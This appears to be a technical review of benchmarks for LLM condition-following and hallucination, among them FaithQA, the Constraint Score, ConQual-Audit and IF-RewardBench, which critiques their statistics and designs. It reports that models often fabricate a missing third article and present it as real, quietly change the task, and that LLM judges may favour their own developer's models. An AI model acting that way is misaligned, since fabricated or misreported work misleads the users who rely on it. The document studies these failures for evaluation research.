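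ConQual-Audit might do better on the made-up summary of a missing article because it extracts some of its conditions from a reference answer. If the reference asks the user to attach the article, the list can include "The response asks for the article". A made-up summary will fail that condition, which lowers recall. Without such a reference, a fluent made-up summary could pass every check, since the verifier only compares the answer's text with the conditions.

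An evaluator could also ask the judge to list every requirement that the answer applies and mark those that the user never stated. This would catch the date limit in "Here are three explorers from before 1600" if the user didn't ask for one, but not a limit that the model applied without saying so. An evaluator can detect that kind of limit when the user asks for *every* explorer who qualifies, because the answer will leave out names that belong on the list.

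### The human study

Hao and colleagues tested the Constraint Score against human grades on 1,000 answers, half to factual questions and half to creative writing tasks. Five paid students graded the answers using online research tools, and a majority vote settled disagreements. For comparison, GPT-4o also gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error, in points | Average difference from humans |
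|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint Score | 0.50 | 0.7 | +0.47 |
| Overall mark | 4.72 | 2.2 | −0.73 |

(The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.)

Judging by Hao and colleagues' figures, the overall mark's main problem seems to be scatter, although they describe the mark as biased. Correcting its average difference of 0.73 points would reduce the mean squared error only to about 4.2. The Constraint Score is slightly lenient.

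The design of the comparison favours the Constraint Score. The annotators followed instructions to split the query into conditions, sort the conditions into the same three levels, mark each one yes or no, and compute the same score, rather than rate how well each answer served the user. If a judge decides that naming Drake ruins the answer to question B and gives it 4 out of 10, an annotator who follows the instructions still gives it 9.3. The study then records an error of 5.3 points for the judge, although many users would agree with the 4.

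The study shows that GPT-4o can carry out this procedure much as people do. Testing whether the procedure measures the right thing would require annotators to grade the answers without seeing the conditions or the weights.

GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so Hao and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude 3 as the judge on a smaller set of 500 examples. The correlation between the two sets of model rankings was 0.93, and they conclude that using GPT-4o as both a test subject and the judge caused little bias. But because the correlation only compares model rankings, two judges could disagree about many individual answers and still rank the models alike. A judge that favours its own answers might also move only one model in the ranking. If the correlation is based on the seven models in the study, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.99.

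### Errors in the list of conditions

The score depends on how the extracting model splits the query into conditions. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trains models with generated checklists, describes four common failures: a checklist can omit a condition, add a spurious one, merge several into one, or split one into too many. For the instruction "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'", a spurious item would be "Is the response engaging?"

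Splitting or merging conditions changes the Constraint Score even if the judge makes no mistakes. The answer to question A that includes Drake scores 7.7 on the five-condition list. If the model merges "explorers" and "from Spain" into one mandatory condition, the total weight falls to 10 and the score to 7.0. If the model keeps those two separate but splits "sailed round the world" into "made a sea voyage" and "went round the world", the total weight rises to 16 and the score to 8.1. Redundant conditions inflate the score in the same way. Anyone from Spain is European, so adding "European" to question A's list adds 2 points of weight without ruling anyone out.

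Li, Zhang and colleagues define a good list of conditions as one in which each condition is necessary, so that every acceptable answer satisfies it, and the conditions together are sufficient, so that only acceptable answers satisfy them all. ConQual-Audit tests both properties with counterexamples. To test whether a condition is necessary, a language model writes an answer that breaks that condition and satisfies all the others. If the judge finds this answer acceptable, the system removes the condition. To test whether the list is sufficient, the model writes an answer that satisfies every condition but goes against the user's preference or the reference answer. If the judge rejects this answer, the system adds a condition that excludes it.

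In one case, a user who dislikes physical sports asks for team-building ideas. The extracted list has four conditions, and a proposal for a "Team Sports Day" satisfies two of them. It passes because the system accepts any answer that satisfies at least half. The audit then removes an unnecessary condition about creative collaborations, which the proposal had satisfied. The proposal now satisfies only one of the three remaining conditions and fails.

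Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran this audit on lists from two older evaluation systems. It removed about 1.8 of the 8.2 conditions per list in ExPerT and 1.5 of the 5.1 in PREF, and rarely added any. This suggests that a fifth or more of the generated conditions were unnecessary. However, these tests used personalised answers, where the requirements are vaguer than in a question about explorers. The audit also used one small model, Qwen3-8B, for every role, so the model may make the same errors when writing counterexamples as when judging them.

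The audit lowered PREF's false acceptance rate only from 100% to 89%, partly because a better list doesn't make the judge more consistent. When PREF's judge checked identical conditions a second time, it repeated only 77% of its decisions.

### Errors in the yes-or-no checks

Hao and colleagues report that GPT-4o is 98.2% accurate and Claude 3.5 is 97.3% accurate at judging whether an answer satisfies a condition. Small differences in accuracy matter when a query has several conditions. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of satisfied conditions, independently, a flawless answer to a query with five conditions gets a perfect score 90% of the time. If the judge wrongly fails 10%, the answer gets a perfect score only 59% of the time.

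Later studies, with more varied conditions, mostly found lower accuracy. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,011 responses from sixteen models to 842 instructions, which had an average of 5.4 conditions each. InfoBench offered only 250 human-labelled responses to 50 instructions for testing judges. For *IF-RewardBench*, two people judged each response against every condition that a script could not check, and a third person made spot checks. Wen and colleagues then tested 22 judges, including 14 that checked conditions one by one.

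| Judge | F1 for satisfied conditions | F1 for broken conditions | Agreement with the correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

The last column gives Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the truth. High scores in the first column are easy to get because responses satisfied 74.6% of the conditions. A judge that always said "yes" would have an F1 of about 0.85 there, roughly level with Llama, but would find no broken conditions. Most of these judges are weakest at finding broken conditions, which is the purpose of a test for omitted conditions.

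The judges did best on conditions about numbers and format, and worst on those about style and role-play. They also did worse when an instruction had more conditions and when a stronger model had written the responses. A majority vote over five samples raised the ranking correlation of GLM-4.6, an open model, from 0.422 to 0.484, and further samples brought no improvement.

*IF-RewardBench* also supports scoring by condition, and its evidence is more independent than that of Hao and colleagues' study. When judges compared whole responses without a list of conditions, their rankings correlated less with the correct ranking. The correlation was 0.513 instead of 0.572 for Gemini-3-Flash, and 0.288 instead of 0.395 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the benefit of the lists may come from the fact that people had corrected them. The correct ranking was also based on the same lists, and placed one response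 above another only if it satisfied every condition that the other did and at least one more. A judge that has to extract its own conditions would probably gain less.

Newer judges did better on a different test. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on 2,458 human-labelled criteria for research reports and records of coding agents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and on unsatisfied ones, so a judge that marks every criterion as satisfied scores 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini-3.1 Pro, reached 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for the human annotators. On the coding records, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the humans 90.5%.

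Peng and colleagues first removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions, or that nobody could check from the available evidence. The best judges therefore seem to match people when the conditions are clear. The choice of judge still matters a lot. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% on the research reports, which is close to guessing.

Smaller comparisons differ on whether an LLM judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, two reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 criteria, and a single LLM judgement agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), which had people check 250 responses, agreement was 0.82 between the judge and an annotator and 0.94 between the two annotators.

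Some conditions don't need a language model at all. Zhao and colleagues compared automatic verdicts with those of three experts on 1,000 conditions:

| Type of condition | One LLM judge | Zhao and colleagues' combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 71.2% | 100% |
| Format | 84.5% | 99.8% |
| Required keywords | 91.0% | 100% |
| Meaning | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| Logic and relations | 82.8% | 89.4% |

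In the combined method, short programs check length, format and keywords. A judge model from a different developer than the model under test checks the other conditions. Most of the improvement comes from the programs. For the explorer questions, a program could count the names, and could check birthplaces if the evaluator had a table of them. Programs can check answers to the book questions in KITAB in the same way.

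### Conditions that an answer satisfies only on the surface

A correct "yes" can still reveal little about a system's ability if the condition was easy to satisfy. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *UNSPECIFIC*, using writing tasks with 39 conditions each. Researchers often create such tasks by having a language model extract conditions from an existing article, which guarantees that at least one text satisfies them all. But the extracted conditions may repeat the article's details, which the tested model can then copy into its own text. For example, one condition required the writer to identify the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organiser of a protest.

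Sharma and colleagues made two changes to the extraction. First, they kept only conditions that two similar articles both satisfied, so the example above became a request to describe the organisation of the protests. This made the conditions more general, but it also made many of them trivial. To find the trivial ones, they had a model write articles from the main task alone. These articles satisfied 53% of the shared conditions for news and 61% for stories, compared with 23% and 30% of the conditions from single articles. These percentages estimate the chance baseline. Second, they made only the trivial conditions harder. For news articles, the two changes together lowered GPT-5 Mini's compliance from 89.7% to 78.2%.

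Sharma and colleagues also had a model summarise each article to a quarter of its length and checked the conditions again. On average, the summaries of news articles still met 28.4% of the conditions that the full articles had satisfied, compared with 63.1% for blog posts. The researchers interpret the losses as a sign of superficial compliance, where a model mentions a requirement without building the text around it.

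A short summary has to leave things out, however. In their control experiment, models wrote articles at the length of the summary from the start. For news, GPT-5 Mini satisfied 80.8% of the shared conditions in its full articles, 38.5% after summarising and 41.5% when it wrote short articles directly, so length explains nearly all of its loss. Llama-3 8B satisfied 6.9% after summarising and 21.3% when it wrote short articles directly, so superficial compliance is a more plausible explanation for that model.

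The results of the summary test also depend on the judge. Three judges gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's full news articles compliance rates between 84.3% and 86.0% on the shared conditions. On the summaries, the rate was 33.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 31.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 14.2% with GPT-5 Nano. Sharma and colleagues also saw signs that judges favour models from their own developer, so they average the scores of Haiku and GPT-5 Nano. They take the close match between the two Claude models as evidence that Haiku is reliable, but models from one developer may well make the same errors. They asked people only how natural the conditions sounded, so the study can't establish which judge was right about the summaries.

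## Closed-book tests for omitted conditions

Hao and colleagues built the Constraint Score to grade answers to their test set, FaithQA. About a quarter of its 20,068 queries test for omitted conditions. These are 3,000 factual questions, 1,000 requests for stories and 1,000 requests for poems. The model receives only the query and has to answer from what it learned in training. The other queries in FaithQA lack an input that the task depends on.

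GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, wrote the queries. For the factual questions, it turned 3,000 Wikidata concepts, divided equally among technology, culture and history, into queries with several conditions each. A language model then judged whether each query was answerable, and human experts checked the result. For the stories and poems, Hao and colleagues wrote 40 conditions by hand and drew random subsets of them. Queries with up to four conditions count as easy, and those with more count as hard. To limit the cost, the researchers tested the models on random samples of 150 questions per topic and difficulty level, so the factual results cover 900 questions.

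At least one impossible task passed validation. This published example requires a poem in which every line has seven words, each "ending with a different vowel (A, E, I, O, U)", but there are only five vowels. Another query requires two traditional festivals that are celebrated only in England and began before 1066, and it is far from clear that two exist. A low score on such a query does not show that the model dropped a condition it could have met.

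### Scores by model

The seven models that Hao and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. These are the results on the factual questions:

| Model | Perfect rate | Average score | Average score of imperfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 57% | 8.93 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 8.62 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 46% | 8.52 | 7.3 |
| Claude 3 | 44% | 8.14 | 6.7 |
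| Claude 3.5 | 37% | 6.73 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 7.86 | 6.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 7.15 | 6.4 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, since every perfect answer scores 10. Claude 3.5 gave nearly twice as many perfect answers as Mistral-7B but had a lower average, because its imperfect answers missed about half of the weighted conditions. This may be because it declined to answer, or gave too few names, when it couldn't find enough candidates. A reply that names nobody fails almost every condition, although many users would prefer it to a wrong name. Hao and colleagues don't report how often Claude 3.5 declined or gave too few names.

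Across FaithQA as a whole, failures on conditions of subject and action were more common than failures on place, time or quantity. Part of the difference may reflect how often each type of condition occurs, since nearly every query has a subject and an action, but many have no place or date.

### More conditions or more obscure subjects

Hao and colleagues conclude that the perfect rate "consistently declines" as the number of conditions grows. Their results by topic don't quite support this:

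| Topic | GPT-4o, easy → hard | LLaMA3-70B, easy → hard | Average of all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 51% → 36% | 48% → 66% | 46% → 33% |
| History | 70% → 43% | 52% → 63% | 48% → 37% |
| Technology | 42% → 53% | 57% → 56% | 42% → 38% |

Across seven models and three topics, the perfect rate fell on the hard questions in 16 of the 21 comparisons and rose in five. With 150 questions in each set, a difference has a standard error of up to 6 points, so LLaMA3-70B's 18-point rise on culture is hard to explain by chance. Two of the other rises are borderline at 11 points each, and the remaining two are one point each. The hard questions were harder on average, especially in culture and history, but not for every model.

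Even the average fall is weak evidence of how the number of conditions affects performance, because Hao and colleagues had GPT-4 write queries with more conditions for more obscure concepts. A model may do worse on the hard questions because they contain more conditions or because it learned less about their subjects. Separating these effects would require an easy and a hard query about each concept.

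The boundary between easy and hard queries is also unclear. In Hao and colleagues' main table, easy queries have up to four conditions, but in their appendix, easy queries have fewer than three and hard ones have more than three. A query with four conditions is therefore easy according to the table and hard according to the appendix, and the appendix does not classify queries with exactly three.

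It is also unclear how GPT-4 counted conditions. The short request for three European explorers from Spain who sailed round the world has five conditions when split up for the Constraint Score, which would make it hard. If GPT-4 had counted this way, very few queries could have had fewer than three conditions, so it probably counted only the restrictions it added to a basic question.

The creative-writing tasks avoid the problem of fame because their conditions are drawn at random. All seven models had lower average scores on stories with more than four conditions. GPT-4o's average fell from 8.41 to 7.58, and its perfect rate from 53% to 22%. Adding conditions would lower the perfect rate even if the model handled each one as well as before, but the average score should then stay about level. The drop in the average score therefore suggests that the conditions became harder to meet as their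 number grew.

Results for poems were less regular. GPT-4o's average fell from 8.51 to 8.06, but Claude 3.5's rose from 8.88 to 9.16, and LLaMA3-70B had a perfect rate of 51% at both levels. Randomly drawn conditions can conflict, and a longer list is more likely to contain a conflict, which may explain some of the decline for stories.

Hao and colleagues found that models often failed conditions on letters and word counts. They attribute this to models processing text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. GPT-4o, which graded the poems, processes text the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that a single LLM judge assessed only 71% of length conditions correctly, which is a reason to treat the poem scores with caution.

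### The significance tests

Hao and colleagues compared every pair of models with a paired t-test, which asks whether the average difference between two models is large relative to its variation across tasks. They used six tasks, including those with a removed input, so each test has five degrees of freedom. With so few, the t distribution has much heavier tails than the normal distribution, and a given difference is weaker evidence. The printed p-values, however, match the normal distribution:

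| Comparison of average scores | t | Printed p | p with 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 2.98 | 0.0029 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA3-8B | 3.72 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o and Mistral-7B | 7.44 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |

After the correction, the same eight differences that Hao and colleagues mark as significant are still significant at the 5% level, but only four are significant at 1%, down from eight. With 21 pairs of models, some differences would look significant by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by 21, the usual strict allowance for this, leaves only two significant differences, both between Mistral-7B and a stronger model. For perfect rates, none of the 21 differences is significant under either distribution.

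These tests check whether one model beats another across six very different tasks, which is hard to establish with a sample of six. They don't show which model did better on factual questions, where LLaMA3-70B led GPT-4o by 8 points over 900 questions. The standard error was about 2.3 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the lead, though errors by the judge could.

### Can fact-checking find the failures?

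If answers that omit a condition are usually true, a fact-checker will miss them. To measure such omissions, Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o examine each factual answer five times for false statements and for missing facts that the query required, and kept the most common verdict. A further step checked the verdict against Wikipedia only when GPT-4o reported a problem, so errors that GPT-4o missed never reached this step.

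The results appear in a column headed "Fact", which Hao and colleagues define as the percentage of hallucinated responses that are factually accurate. For easy history questions, the value is 30.0 for GPT-4o and 72.0 for GPT-4o-mini. Applied to 100 answers, the definition gives:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70 | 47 |
| Imperfect but factually accurate | 9 | 38 |
| Imperfect, with a factual problem | 21 | 15 |

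A fact-checker would therefore catch 21 of GPT-4o's 30 failures but only 15 of GPT-4o-mini's 53. GPT-4o had a lower value than GPT-4o-mini in all six combinations of topic and difficulty, as did LLaMA3-70B than LLaMA3-8B. By the definition, these lower values mean that fact-checking works better on the larger models, but Hao and colleagues conclude that it becomes less effective as models grow.

The printed definition may be wrong. The column's full name, "Factual Verifiable Hallucination Rate", suggests the share of failures that a fact-check can detect. If the column reports that share, the conclusion follows, and GPT-4o gave 9 answers with a factual problem while GPT-4o-mini gave 38. This reading also fits Hao and colleagues' remark that larger models give fewer factually incorrect responses. Under the printed definition, GPT-4o would have given more such responses than GPT-4o-mini in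 all six combinations, which seems unlikely. We can't be sure without the individual verdicts, so the column is weak evidence in either direction.

### Famous answers and knowledge overshadowing

Hao and colleagues noticed that, in the answers they read, models often named famous subjects that didn't qualify, such as Magellan, and sometimes mentioned the problem themselves. Asked for the pre-1066 festivals found only in England, GPT-4o offered Midsummer, "despite being widely celebrated in Scandinavia and Baltic States". They suggest that training on instructions encourages such remarks because it rewards models for explaining their reasoning. They don't count how often either pattern occurs, so it is hard to tell whether these answers are typical.

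For the preference for famous subjects, they point to an effect called knowledge overshadowing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, define it for a prompt with two conditions, A and B. Condition A overshadows B if the model's probabilities for an answer y are nearly the same with and without B:

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

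The model then answers as if the prompt omitted B, much as it would under the reduced set of conditions in Hao and colleagues' definition.

Zhang and colleagues first looked for the effect in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By their count, the training text mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and never mentioned female ones, but the count must have missed something, since the model named Li. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Einstein, although positive statements outnumbered negative ones by only about 1.6 to 1. These are selected examples, so they don't provide an error rate.

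Their controlled experiments are more informative. They trained existing models on invented facts in which one version of a condition, such as being or not being a renowned physicist, was far more common than the other. They then measured how often the model gave the common condition's answer to prompts with the rare condition, as a percentage of how often it gave that answer where it was correct. For Llama-2-7B, raising the imbalance from 10:1 to 100:1 raised this percentage from 46% to 71% for questions about time and from 73% to 83% for questions with a negation. Models may therefore be especially likely to ignore exclusions such as "not born in Portugal".

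Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned these observations into a formula. If P is the number of training examples with the common condition divided by the number with the rare one, the relative error rate is

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants that depend on the experiment. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. The same form applies to the size of the model and to the length of the prompt relative to the words that state the rare condition. They fitted the formula to models trained from scratch on random strings of tokens. When they used it to predict the error rates of models trained on ordinary sentences, the predictions were off by 8% on average. The formula has no upper limit, so it can hold only over a certain range. In the 2024 experiments, two models had already reached 100% at an imbalance of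 100:1.

Prompt length matters most for questions with many conditions, because each added condition makes any one short condition a smaller part of the prompt, which should make it easier to overshadow. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Schrödinger's cat. Asked briefly about a *dead* cat placed in the box, GPT-4o said the chance of finding it alive was 0%. When a longer description listed the contents of the box, again including a dead cat, GPT-4o said 50%. This is a single case, and the two prompts differ in more than length.

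The claim that larger models should overshadow more fits FaithQA poorly, since GPT-4o had a higher perfect rate than GPT-4o-mini, and LLaMA3-70B a higher one than LLaMA3-8B. Both findings can be true, because a larger model also knows more obscure people and so has more qualifying candidates to name. Zhang and colleagues' own evidence on size is also uneven. Within the Pythia family, the average error rate in the 2024 experiments rose only from 77% to 82% while the parameter count grew about seventeenfold.

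FaithQA can't show whether overshadowing causes the failures it records. Its hard questions are about obscure concepts and have more conditions, and the theory predicts more errors from both. In Hu and colleagues' test, models chose between two named scientists and erred less often when the wrong one was more famous, which is some evidence against a simple version of the theory.

Zhang and colleagues do offer a way to test for overshadowing in a particular answer. They delete words from the prompt and compare the model's probabilities for each possible next token y before and after:

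log [ p(y | full prompt) / p(y | prompt without the words) ]

In one reported example, the Qwen chat model named Yoshua Bengio, who is not African, when asked for a very famous African machine-learning researcher. If deleting "African" from the question barely changes the probability of "Bengio", the word had little influence on that answer. This comparison is more direct evidence of an omitted condition than the answer alone, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

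The comparison can also help correct answers. After their method, CoDA, identifies the neglected words, it favours tokens that those words make more likely. On their own test of overshadowing, this raised Mistral-7B's share of exactly correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%.

### Conditions that real users set

GPT-4 wrote FaithQA's questions, so they may differ from what people ask. For *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) collected 7,523 requests from a public set of a million chats with language models. They kept the 10% of opening messages that a model most confidently identified as requests for text under certain conditions, and GPT-4o split each request into its conditions. Requests had an average of 3.25 conditions, so a typical one would count as easy in FaithQA. The best of fourteen models, DeepSeek-V3, met every condition in about 70% of the requests. DeepSeek-V3 also judged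 the responses, but three other judges ranked it first on a smaller sample.

Requests with more conditions were less likely to get a fully compliant answer, but the share of individual conditions that models met stayed about the same. That stable share differs from the result on FaithQA's stories, where the average score fell, and is not what we would expect from overshadowing by length. However, Lior and colleagues did not control what users asked for. Some of the requests with many conditions were attempts to trick the model into saying something forbidden, so requests with many conditions may differ from simpler ones in other ways too.

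Length conditions were the hardest for models to meet, followed by format conditions, and conditions about emphasis were among the easiest. The most common types told the model what to include, avoid or emphasise. None of the eight types is specifically about facts that must be true of a named person or thing, such as a birthplace. Lior and colleagues selected requests to write text, which would have removed many questions with such conditions, so the lack of such a type doesn't show that these questions are rare.

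In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) took conditions from the same collection of chats but left out those on content, partly because they were difficult to extract. Their 1,446 conditions are about form and style, for example "Don't use any pronouns". They also removed conditions that models tend to meet without being told. For each condition, they collected answers to 100 tasks that didn't state it, and kept the condition only if at least 70% of the answers broke it. This limits compliance by chance to 30%, a safeguard that FaithQA lacks.

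The conditions in SEQUOR come from real users, but a language model wrote the tasks. Each conversation has 50 turns, and the model being tested has to follow its conditions throughout. With one condition, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three conditions, it fell by 38% when all three were given at the start and by 63% when the second and third were added later.

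The absolute scores are probably too low, because the judge rejected 11.5% of answers that were meant to satisfy their condition. If these errors are independent, a flawless model would pass about 69% of checks that require meeting three conditions at once. But a constant error rate would not explain why scores fall during the conversation.

WildIFEval and SEQUOR show that models fail to follow conditions that real users set, so models' failures on FaithQA are not just a product of artificial wording. But neither can show how often a model would ignore "from Spain" in an ordinary factual question.

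### Models that reason before answering

Hao and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including several reasoning models, on conversations with conditions on form or style. In one part of the test, short programs check requirements such as putting a keyword at an exact position. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on that part but met every condition in only 48.4% of the tasks.

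Results for different numbers of conditions, averaged over fourteen models, give another indication of whether extra conditions overload a model:

| Conditions | Tasks with every condition met | Expected if conditions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.7% |

The observed fall is less steep than it would be if models met each condition independently, and models met individual conditions about as often in longer lists as in shorter ones. Averaging over strong and weak models makes the fall look gentler, but most models show the same pattern on their own, with a rate for three conditions that is about a third of their rate for one. Xu and colleagues also kept only tasks that a strong model had solved in up to eight attempts. This removed impossible or extremely difficult combinations, which random draws like those for FaithQA's stories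 may include.

Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Responses also became much longer, growing from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000 for the Qwen models. An earlier study of the pitfalls of reasoning for following instructions, *When Thinking Fails* (2025), used two older test sets and measured the share of conditions met in each instruction. Xu and colleagues count a response as correct only if it meets every condition, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

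A model can check a word count or a keyword by looking at its own draft, but to check a factual condition it has to recall the relevant fact. Reasoning could still help GPT-4o's successors with the explorer question, because a model that recalls Magellan's birthplace before it writes his name can choose someone else. Reasoning can't help much if the model has never learned of a third explorer who qualifies. Hu and colleagues also found, using questions about pairs of scientists, that reasoning models still drop conditions whose facts they know.

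## Tests that take away something the question depends on

An evaluator can test for invention rather than omission by setting a task that needs several inputs and leaving one out. Suppose a user writes "Compare these three accounts of Elcano's voyage" and attaches only two. The model can point out the gap, make up a third account, or compare the two it has without saying that one is missing. Unless it points out the gap, the user may never learn that an account was missing.

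### FaithQA's missing inputs

Three quarters of the tasks in FaithQA leave out material that the model needs. Hao and colleagues collected 200 news reports, 50 each on culture, health, history and technology, and wrote the task prompts by hand. In 3,210 response-evaluation tasks, the model is supposed to receive a query, an article and a response, and judge how well the response answers the query, but one of the three is missing. In 11,858 article-analysis tasks, the model is supposed to receive three articles on one topic but gets only two. In half of these tasks it is told to summarize and compare the articles, and in the other half to explain how they relate to each other. The correct reply is to ask for the missing text or to decline.

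These are the results for the same seven 2024 models:

| Model | Perfect rate, evaluating a response | Perfect rate, relating articles | Perfect rate, summarising articles | Average score on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 12% | 6% | 7.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 14% | 7% | 7.71 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 7% | 7% | 4% | 7.35 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11% | 11% | 7% | 7.24 |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 15% | 9% | 7.87 |
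| Claude 3 | 22% | 8% | 5% | 7.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 22% | 11% | 6.08 |

GPT-4o gave a perfect reply to only 6% of the summary tasks, yet it averaged 7.60 out of 10 on them. If the only condition had been to notice the missing article, every answer would have scored 0 or 10, and the average would have been 0.6. The lists must have included other conditions, which GPT-4o's answers met. For example, a list might give equal weight to four conditions, one for summarising each of three articles and one for comparing them. If the third article is missing, an answer that makes it up fails one condition and scores 7.5. GPT-4o's imperfect summaries averaged 7.4, which counts as partial satisfaction on Hao and colleagues' scale.

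The perfect rate is a better measure than the average score here, because these tasks are meant to test one decision, and a high average mostly reflects competent work on the articles that were present. The two measures also rank the models differently. Mistral-7B had the highest perfect rate and the lowest average score on both article-analysis tasks.

In the table, GPT-4o-mini had higher perfect rates than GPT-4o on all three tasks, and LLaMA3-8B had higher perfect rates than LLaMA3-70B. This contradicts Hao and colleagues' statement that larger models did slightly better, but the gaps are at most four points, which is within sampling error for about 150 questions.

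### Making up an article or changing the task

Hao and colleagues sorted the failures on the article-analysis tasks into three groups: the model invented a third article, it failed to say clearly that there were only two, or it did something else. Averaged over the three topics they report, GPT-4o invented an article in 86% of its failures and failed to say clearly that there were only two in 11%. Five of the other models invented an article in 85% to 89% of their failures, and Mistral-7B did so in 67%.

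Hao and colleagues treat miscounting as still following the prompt, and say they report the share of inventions as the hallucination rate. But the three shares add up to 100% with no group for correct replies, so they are probably shares of failures, which don't measure how often a model fails.

The invention group also combines two kinds of answer. Some models fabricated an article and presented it as real, while others labeled the article hypothetical and then continued. A user can spot the second kind at once. Hao and colleagues describe both but don't count them separately.

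In the response-evaluation tasks, models often changed the task instead. In one example, GPT-4o was not given the query and judged how well the response summarised the article. Averaged over models and topics, models replied correctly 30% of the time when the response was missing, 13% when the query was missing and 10% when the article was missing. These rates may differ because a model without the query can still grade the response as a summary, and one without the article can grade it from memory, but a model without the response has nothing to grade.

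### How far to trust these numbers

The captions of two detailed tables seem to be swapped. One table has columns for a missing query, response and article, which fits the response-evaluation tasks, but its caption refers to article analysis. The other gives counts of invented articles under a caption about response evaluation. The breakdowns above match each table with the other's caption.

Even then, the detailed results don't all match the main ones. GPT-4o's twelve detailed cells average 0.25, but its perfect rate in the main table is 0.09. Claude 3's cells average 0.33, compared with 0.22 in the main table, while Claude 3.5's average matches its main figure of 0.29. Unequal numbers of questions per cell could explain some of these differences, but not Mistral-7B's main figure of 0.23, because none of its cells is above 0.13. Its cells average 0.02, so the main figure may have a misplaced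 decimal point.

Every detailed value is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 questions per cell. One question then moves a result by about 7 points, so comparisons between topics mean little. (Twelve cells of 15 would also make 180 questions, and Hao and colleagues list 150.)

The biggest gap in the design is that Hao and colleagues report no results for the same tasks with every input present. A model that always replied "Something is missing, please attach it" would score 100% on these tasks but be useless. We can't tell whether Claude 3.5's higher rate on response evaluation comes from better reading or from a greater tendency to object.

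A control would also reveal problems with the tasks themselves. One task is to explain how Article 1 contradicts Article 2 but supports Article 3. Three news reports on the same topic may not be related that way, so a model might have to invent a contradiction even when given all three. Hao and colleagues attribute the failures partly to long inputs, but testing that claim requires a comparison with short ones.

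### Measuring false alarms

FaithEval, a 2024 test by Ming and colleagues, removes a detail instead of a whole input. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, gives an example that asks whether more people drove alone or shared a car in 2009. The context has 2009 figures for driving alone but only 2015 figures for sharing a car, so the right answer is "unknown". The version of FaithEval described in *Thomson* has 2,400 such questions and 1,500 in which documents contradict each other and the model must report the conflict. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, also uses FaithEval's counterfactual contexts, where the model must follow a text that contradicts common knowledge.

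A model that always answers "unknown" gets full marks on the unanswerable part. It would fail the counterfactual part, but the two parts use different questions, so a gap between their scores could come from the questions themselves.

*RefusalBench* (2025) alters questions that all the leading models in its evaluation had answered correctly, so a failure on an altered question is unlikely to mean that the original was too hard. It reports both missed and false refusals. Human checkers approved 93.1% of the short-answer items and 88.3% of those with several documents, so flawed items probably account for some apparent errors.

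Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built the control into every question. Each of their 3,344 items pairs one question with two nearly identical contexts, one that contains the evidence and one from which they removed, replaced or blurred it. The prompt tells the model to use only the context and to say "I don't know" if the context is insufficient. They measured

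- over-answering: the share of questions that the model answers without the evidence
- over-abstention: the share on which it says "I don't know" despite having the evidence
- the pair score: the share on which it answers correctly with the evidence and abstains without it

They tested 39 set-ups, which are 27 open models with twelve of them run both with and without reasoning. Five of the results show the range:

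| Set-up | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 17% | 9% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 7% | 58% |
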